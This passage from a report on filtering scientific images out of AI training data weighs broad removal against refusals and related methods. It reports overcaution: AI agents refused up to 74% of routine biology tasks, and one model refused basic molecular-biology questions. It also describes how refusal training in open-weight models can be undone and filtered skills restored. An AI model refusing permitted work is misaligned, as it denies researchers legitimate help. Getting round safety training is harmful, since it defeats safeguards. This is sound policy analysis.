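To label training data for SafeVision, Xu and colleagues first used a fast classifier to find possibly harmful pictures in LAION-400M. They then gave four vision-language models each picture and the definition of its category. A picture kept its harmful label only if all four models classified it as belonging to that category. Two of the models came from the same family, InternVL, so their errors were probably not independent.

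In later rounds of training, the team replaced unanimity with a weighted vote that included SafeVision. The team increased SafeVision's share of the vote each round because it assumed the model was becoming more accurate. By the fourth round, the vote was removing less than 1% of the remaining data. That shows the labels had become stable, but they could still be wrong where the voting models shared a mistake.

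Agreement among the models also can't correct a definition that is too broad. If a category covers any image of a cigarette, all four models could correctly agree that a stop-smoking poster belongs in it. And if borderline pictures drop out of the training data because the models disagree about them, the new classifier has fewer examples of the cases where it most needs them.

### Written policies with exceptions

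LlavaGuard takes a written policy as input along with each image. For each of nine categories, the policy lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain. The category for weapons and substance abuse forbids images about producing illegal substances, but allows weapons in a legal and safe context, factual information about legal drugs, and general educational material on how substances are made.

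These exceptions can save many images. In ImageNet, LlavaGuard placed about 36,000 pictures in the category for weapons and substances but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. Filtering out the whole category would have removed more than three times as many pictures as filtering out only those rated unsafe.

A policy for laboratory images could have the same form. It might forbid images that contain readable instructions, quantities or assembly diagrams for making a listed agent, and allow images of teaching laboratories, protective equipment, warning symbols and clinical procedures.

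Rules in a filter's policy can conflict. LlavaGuard's nudity policy forbids visible genitalia but allows educational content about the human body, so a photograph in a gynaecology textbook falls under both rules. A developer who wants to keep such pictures has to state that the educational exception takes priority.

The classifier also has to follow the policy. Helff and colleagues tested this with images that are unsafe under LlavaGuard's normal policy, after changing the policy to allow the whole category. Their published scores imply that the larger LlavaGuard model correctly accepted about 89% of these images. A model that called everything safe would score 100% on this test, so the researchers combined the result with ordinary accuracy. Permission for a whole category is also easier to apply than an exception for teaching, which requires the model to recognise a picture's purpose.

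Small models are the affordable ones to run on a large corpus, but they may be worse at following new rules. Xu and colleagues gave SafeVision written definitions and examples for eight categories it had not been trained on, such as guns, fire and cocaine. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as general-purpose models. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to keep using its original categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

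### Different thresholds for different fields

A filter can score all images the same way but require a higher score before it removes those from fields where false positives are likely. For the file-path classifier described earlier, raising the threshold only for Linux paths would have cut the false positive rate on those paths from 24% to 2%.

A higher threshold for one field also lowers recall in that field. In the invented corpus, where all the hazardous images are laboratory images, reducing the loss of harmless images from 30% to 9% also reduces recall from 95% to 80%. Separate thresholds make more sense where a filter gives high scores to images from a field that contains almost no hazards, as a chemical-weapons filter might do with images of hospital pharmacies. Even then, the developer needs a reliable way to assign images to fields and enough hazardous examples from each field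 to measure what the higher threshold misses.

### Trusted sources

A developer can also exempt selected sources from the coarse filter, or add their images after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues similarly replaced removed documents with harmless biology text. Open-access journals are a good source because their figures come with informative captions. Liang and colleagues collected 524,804 image-text pairs from open-access articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers.

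Even a collection of that size included pictures for only 3,096 of the 19,703 terms in the team's medical vocabulary. Researchers also rarely publish photographs of everyday scenes such as an untidy bench or a badly assembled condenser. Museums, universities and teaching hospitals could supply some of these. Images from trusted sources still need a narrow check, because a journal figure can contain a dangerous method.

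### Replacing a caption and keeping its picture

If only the caption triggered the filter, the developer can delete the caption and keep the picture. The poison-control chart mentioned earlier could then stay in the corpus. Deleting a caption is roughly like removing individual tokens from a text.

CLIP can't train on a picture without text, so the picture needs a new caption. Automatic rewriting is already common. For PhenoLIP, Liang and colleagues used a language model to clean up captions and write separate ones for the parts of multi-panel figures. In one comparison, this and splitting the figures raised the share of images whose correct caption ranked in the model's top ten from 58.9% to 60.1%. But their language model was given the original caption and a paragraph from the article, and one given only the picture might write "a chart with coloured boxes" and lose the scientific terms.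 The picture also needs its own check, in case the dangerous information is printed in it.

### Giving the surviving images more weight

When a filter removes more of one group than of others, a developer can make the group's surviving images count for more in training. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 to correct the gender imbalance that its filters had caused. The method has three steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of random images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
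2. Train a classifier to estimate which of the two datasets an image came from.
3. Give each image x in the filtered dataset the weight P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so training treats the image as if it appeared four times. In OpenAI's earlier example of cats and dogs, each remaining dog image needs twice the weight of each remaining cat image.

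OpenAI used a weak classifier, a linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, because it wanted the classifier to recognise the broad kinds of image that the filter had affected. A more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead. After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" in the captions shrank from 14% and 6% to about 1% in either direction. The model's pictures also became more like those of the unfiltered model on the biased prompts that OpenAI had found earlier.

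If the filter removed 30% of the laboratory images in the invented corpus, each remaining image would need a weight of about 1.4. If it removed 99%, the weight would have to be about 100. Weights that large are risky, because OpenAI found that the images its models reproduced almost exactly were those with many near-copies in the training data. If the filter removed every image in a group, no images would be left to reweight.

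Reweighting restores a group's share of the training data but not its variety. If a filter removes every picture of a fume hood, repeating the remaining laboratory images will not teach a model about fume hoods. Hazardous images that the filter missed would also gain weight, since they resemble the removed ones. A weak classifier may fail to detect a small scientific field. A developer can check whether a field is still underrepresented by counting words such as "microscope" in the captions, multiplying each by the weight of its image, and comparing the result with the unfiltered data.

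### Marking dangerous material instead of deleting it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, kept dangerous text in the training data and taught language models to treat it differently. Their method, Token Inoculation, works as follows:

1. A scoring rule compares each sentence with two sets of keywords, one about manipulating pathogens and one about clinical medicine.
2. If a sentence scores above a threshold, a special marker goes in front of it, and the model continues its training on the marked text.
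3. The model then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent.
4. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker to users, so the model refuses by default.

Training a 14-billion-parameter model with the marker lowered its accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refused most questions. Its average on three groups of harmless questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained only to refuse scored 47.9% on the harmless questions and refused 97 of 166 virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained with the marker.

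Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs to know dangerous material to recognise what it should refuse. To test this, they trained models with different shares of correct answers to hazardous questions. The models that retained more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones. This is an argument against deletion, but the study compared their method with refusal training and with ways of making a finished model forget, not with filtering the data before training.

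Coarse marking can also weaken a model. The best results on multiple-choice questions came from marking about 40% of the sentences in a collection of biology papers. Marking 86% made the models worse at virology, while marking 25% left more hazardous answers available. The method worked fairly well even with no sentences marked, so much of the benefit came from the final training on questions and refusals.

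A developer training a model that takes pictures and answers in text could put a marker in front of each flagged picture and its caption, then teach the model to refuse dangerous questions about such pictures when the marker is absent. No one appears to have tried this with images. A wrongly flagged photograph of a student at a fume hood would stay in the training data, so the model could still learn what a fume hood looks like. But if most laboratory pictures carried the marker, the model might start refusing ordinary laboratory questions.

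Other kinds of model would be harder to adapt. An image generator produces pictures, so it would need a separate component to refuse, or training that pairs dangerous prompts with harmless pictures. CLIP only produces embeddings, so it cannot refuse. The method also depends on the company controlling the marker. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have a copy of the model, so a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download could not rely on marking alone.

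## When is broad removal worth its cost?

Narrowing a filter takes labelled images, expert time and repeated tests, and even a careful filter misses some dangerous material. A developer might instead remove nearly everything on a sensitive subject and accept the loss of the harmless images. The case for this has three premises: adding a missing skill later is easier than erasing a learned one, safeguards on a finished product fail once anyone can download the model, and most people don't need specialist knowledge. Nearly all the published debate is about text, so its conclusions may not hold for images.

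### Is knowledge easier to add than to erase?

OpenAI explained in 2022 that it set DALL·E 2's filters to catch as many violent and sexual images as possible because it could add training data later.

Later research supports the idea that learned knowledge is hard to erase. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes experiments in which a technique for erasing knowledge after training only suppressed it, and a small amount of further training brought it back.

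Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, has restored training material that a filter removed. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), an adult-content filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data for version 2.0, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter, trained the model further and released version 2.1 a few weeks after version 2.0. It reported better anatomy and hands but published no measurements.

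Stability AI learned of the problem from its users, and people are among the most common subjects of pictures. Few users would notice that a model confuses two kinds of condenser, so a developer might never learn that it should add the missing pictures. The developer would also have to tell harmless pictures from dangerous ones before adding them, and a good enough method could have kept the harmless ones in the first place. This is less of an obstacle if the added pictures come from known sources, because checking a few hundred thousand of those is much easier than checking billions from the web.

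If developers can easily add knowledge to a filtered model, attackers who have the model and suitable data could also restore a filtered skill, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models. The argument for filtering broadly and adding knowledge later is therefore strongest for models that a company keeps on its own computers. But those models also need broad removal least, because the company can block dangerous requests.

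### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters on requests and answers, and can cheaply undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is therefore more attractive than trying to guard it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when it trained an open-weight model.

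Other developers rely mainly on refusals. Reflection, an American company, released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026 without filters for individual hazards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Someone who downloads the model could train it to answer more harmful requests.

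Reflection also tested Beam on practical virology, with questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Beam answered 52% of the text-only questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts. But Reflection left out the questions that require images, which make up 172 of the full test's 279.

That proportion is one of the better reasons to think laboratory pictures matter for safety. If solving problems in a virology laboratory often depends on what a person can see, a model that can't interpret such pictures would be less help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. It would also help ordinary virologists less, since the test covers skills they use in legitimate work and excludes explicitly hazardous material.

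The main objection is that filtering doesn't protect an open-weight model for long. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is not enough, because attackers can train the model on the missing material or include it in their prompt. O'Brien worried that the paper had been too optimistic. In 2025, O'Brien had thought that a model would add little for attackers who already had the relevant documents, but a year later considered this a failure of foresight, because AI agents had become so useful even to people with expertise.

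A broad image filter may add less lasting protection than the number of images it removes suggests. Most of the extra images it removes are ordinary photographs of laboratories. An attacker could collect similar ones from the web, although retraining a model on them would still take skill and time. The dangerous images are harder to find, and an accurate narrow filter would remove those too.

### Who needs specialist knowledge?

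The third premise is that only a small group of scientists benefits from detailed knowledge of subjects such as virology, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. Sarah Edwards, a British MP, raised a related point at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 by asking why developers need to train models on everything if the public sector will use them for specific tasks.

This argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 biology prompts into three groups and recommended different access to each.

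| Group | Example | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | Protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens | No general users; developers should also leave it out of training data |
| Dual-use biomedical research | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | Harmless topics, and general questions about risky ones | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues recommend excluding only the narrow first group from training data. A photograph of a student at a fume hood would belong in the last group, which models should never refuse to discuss. Most people don't engineer viruses, which may justify restricting the middle group, but not removing pictures of ordinary laboratory work, because students, technicians and nurses also use that kind of knowledge.

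The number of users is also a poor measure of what knowledge is worth. A few researchers who use a model to develop a vaccine could benefit millions of people who never ask it about biology.

### Anthropic's objection and O'Brien's reply

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right way to keep models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that a model without the knowledge can't help an attacker who tricks it past its safeguards or steals its weights.

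But when Anthropic removed only information directly about such weapons, the model's abilities in those areas changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved them, but would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry and making the models much less useful for science. Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to beneficial research. The company preferred separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

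Anthropic's earlier published result is compatible with Wei's description of a small effect. Chen and colleagues reported a reduction of less than three percentage points on the test, although it sounds more favourable when expressed as 33%.

In another field, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept most of its improvement despite the removal.

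O'Brien replied to Wei in 2026, agreeing that simple filters would struggle to be precise but arguing that Wei's account left out the evidence needed to judge it. O'Brien asked:

- how much dangerous ability the models lost compared with neighbouring, legitimate knowledge
- whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages
- whether it had tried to repair any loss with further training on safe data, or replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field
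- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks
- whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

If Anthropic used a coarse filter and replaced nothing, its result would apply to coarse filtering, not to all broad filtering. Outsiders can't tell without details of the method. But O'Brien's own evidence came from models with about 7 billion parameters, much smaller than leading models.

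O'Brien said that a good study of how the effects of filtering change with model size would answer many of these questions. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more skill from larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but the largest model in either study had 3 billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion. A much more capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from its other knowledge, which would weaken the trend.

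### One model for the public and another for specialists

O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid choosing between safety and science. A developer would train one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. The general version would serve more than 99% of users and might know as much biology as a first-year PhD student. The specialist version would be trained further on the removed material, and only registered users such as biologists could use it.

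According to Anthropic, training two separate leading models would be prohibitively expensive. O'Brien's proposal avoids most of that cost because the two versions share the longest stage of training. The developer would still have to finish, test and secure both. The specialist version would also contain knowledge that someone could steal, which is a risk that filtering is supposed to remove.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a method that needs only one training run. It adds extra neurons to every layer of a model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology module learns, while the general part of the model stays frozen. The developer can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 combinations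 of modules.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the data. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but not how well they did practical tasks, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Anthropic warns that some dangerous knowledge may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate the two.

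A specialist version of the model or a restricted module could reduce the loss from a coarse image filter, because laboratory pictures would go there instead of being deleted. But the developer would still need a classifier to decide which pictures to put there. If it sent every picture of a fume hood there, only registered users such as chemists could use what the model had learned from them, which would exclude school pupils. Schools, small clinics and independent researchers might also find it harder to register than large universities.

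### What if the model can look things up?

A model with web access can find information missing from its training data, and a user can supply it directly. Wei expected this to make filtering less useful as models did more of their own research. Anthropic also tried to filter the data that teaches models to do such research, but this did not provide enough assurance against misuse.

Legitimate users can also give a model information that is missing from its training data. A pharmacist, for example, can give it a reference page on a rare toxin it never learned about. If this works equally well for malicious users, it reduces both the benefit of filtering and the harm filtering does to legitimate users.

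As explained earlier, a reference photograph may help a model less than a reference text does, so removing images broadly could have a more lasting effect on the model's visual skills, for both scientists and attackers. But an attacker who finds a written procedure may need little help from pictures, while a pathologist who wants a second opinion on a slide depends on them.

### Blocking requests instead

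The main alternative is to leave harmless science in the training data and block dangerous requests when people use the model. This approach also makes many mistakes. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gives results from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, which tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. Nearly every combination of model and software refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

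Most refusals came from the companies' automatic filters, not from the models themselves. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused 4%. According to LatchBio, the routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen" that could trigger a filter, while the hazardous ones were deliberately written without obvious warning signs. Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology group American Wetware described his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration."

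In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick, an expert in the subject, scored their answers between 60% and 85%. This was only one question, but the researchers also reported that an earlier Opus had refused to explain the basic term "k-mer", which means a short stretch of DNA letters.

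A company can correct such mistakes much faster than it can retrain a model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 "related biology" prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, an increase of about 28 prompts. It still refused almost all of the high-risk prompts.

That flexibility can also weaken protection. In about a month, the share of high-risk prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to the companies' automatic blocks.

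Users can see when a model refuses, so they can complain or try another model, as Constantinides and Quick did. If a model misreads a photograph because a training filter removed similar ones, it may give a confident wrong answer, and the user has no way to know why. A high refusal rate may therefore do less harm than removing an equally large share of the training images, though it is more annoying.

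Refusals may also become more accurate as models improve. Reflection found that increasing the size of the model it used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7%, but also lowered its success with harmful requests by 3.1%.

### Who decides, and who bears the loss?

Developers choose the filters, but students, doctors, technicians and researchers bear much of the loss when a filter removes harmless scientific images. They usually have no say in the choice and may not know about it. One researcher told Fortune that companies avoid revealing details of their training data because of competition and copyright risks.

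The same methods can suppress political information. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that researchers who make AI safer are also building tools for censors. It cites reports that Chinese companies use lists of political keywords to filter "problematic" material from training data. The effects can spread to other countries, because foreign developers train on the same public text. Western models have avoided some political subjects when users wrote in simplified Chinese, although their developers may not have intended this.

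Filtering training data is harder to misuse than other methods because it requires access to the training process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. But its effects are harder for users to get around than a blocked answer, because a model can't readily supply facts it never learned unless someone gives them to it. The owner of a filter that removes photographs of laboratories could make it remove photographs of protests by changing the examples used to train it, and outsiders would find it hard to detect either kind of removal.

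Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They recommend giving independent auditors access to training data and policies, developing standard tests for suppressed information, and keeping a variety of competing models. They also discuss the view that the danger is exaggerated, since governments can already ban models outright and courts in democracies can limit abuse.

Their support for variety conflicts with a proposal for developers to share data filters. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, government institutes and civil society listed shared filters among their research priorities. They reasoned that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from training on material such as bioweapon protocols or child sexual abuse images. Marshall and colleagues also favour common boundaries, because an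 attacker can otherwise combine answers from models with different rules.

Both arguments are persuasive for narrow filters, but a shared coarse filter would spread the same mistakes to every developer that used it. If one model has never learned to interpret pictures of culture plates, a biologist can switch to another, unless all the developers have removed the same pictures.

### When is each argument strongest for images?

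Broad removal is easiest to justify when the picture itself is harmful and its subject has few legitimate uses. Sexual images are a better example than laboratory photographs, because a viewer can misuse them without further knowledge. Wei similarly allowed that filtering might make more sense for threats that involve little dual-use information. However, image generators trained on strictly filtered data still produce some unsafe pictures.

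The case for broad removal is also stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so any dangerous knowledge in them stays there. But if it removes too many harmless images, it can correct the mistake in its next release.

The argument for broad removal of laboratory pictures would be convincing if tests showed that a model trained on narrowly filtered data could still help with dangerous laboratory work by interpreting photographs, and that a broad filter prevented this for long enough to matter. No published experiment appears to have tested either claim.

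Broad removal is hardest to justify when a company hosts the model itself and people use it to interpret scientific or medical images. The company can check the request along with the picture, restrict the few dangerous uses and correct its mistakes within days. Broad removal is also hard to justify when the danger lies in printed instructions, because removing photographs of glassware would leave the instructions in the data.

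The harm done by broad removal also depends on what the model is used for. If an image generator draws a fume hood badly, a teacher can use a real photograph instead, but someone could get hurt if a model that advises a laboratory can't recognise a badly assembled condenser.
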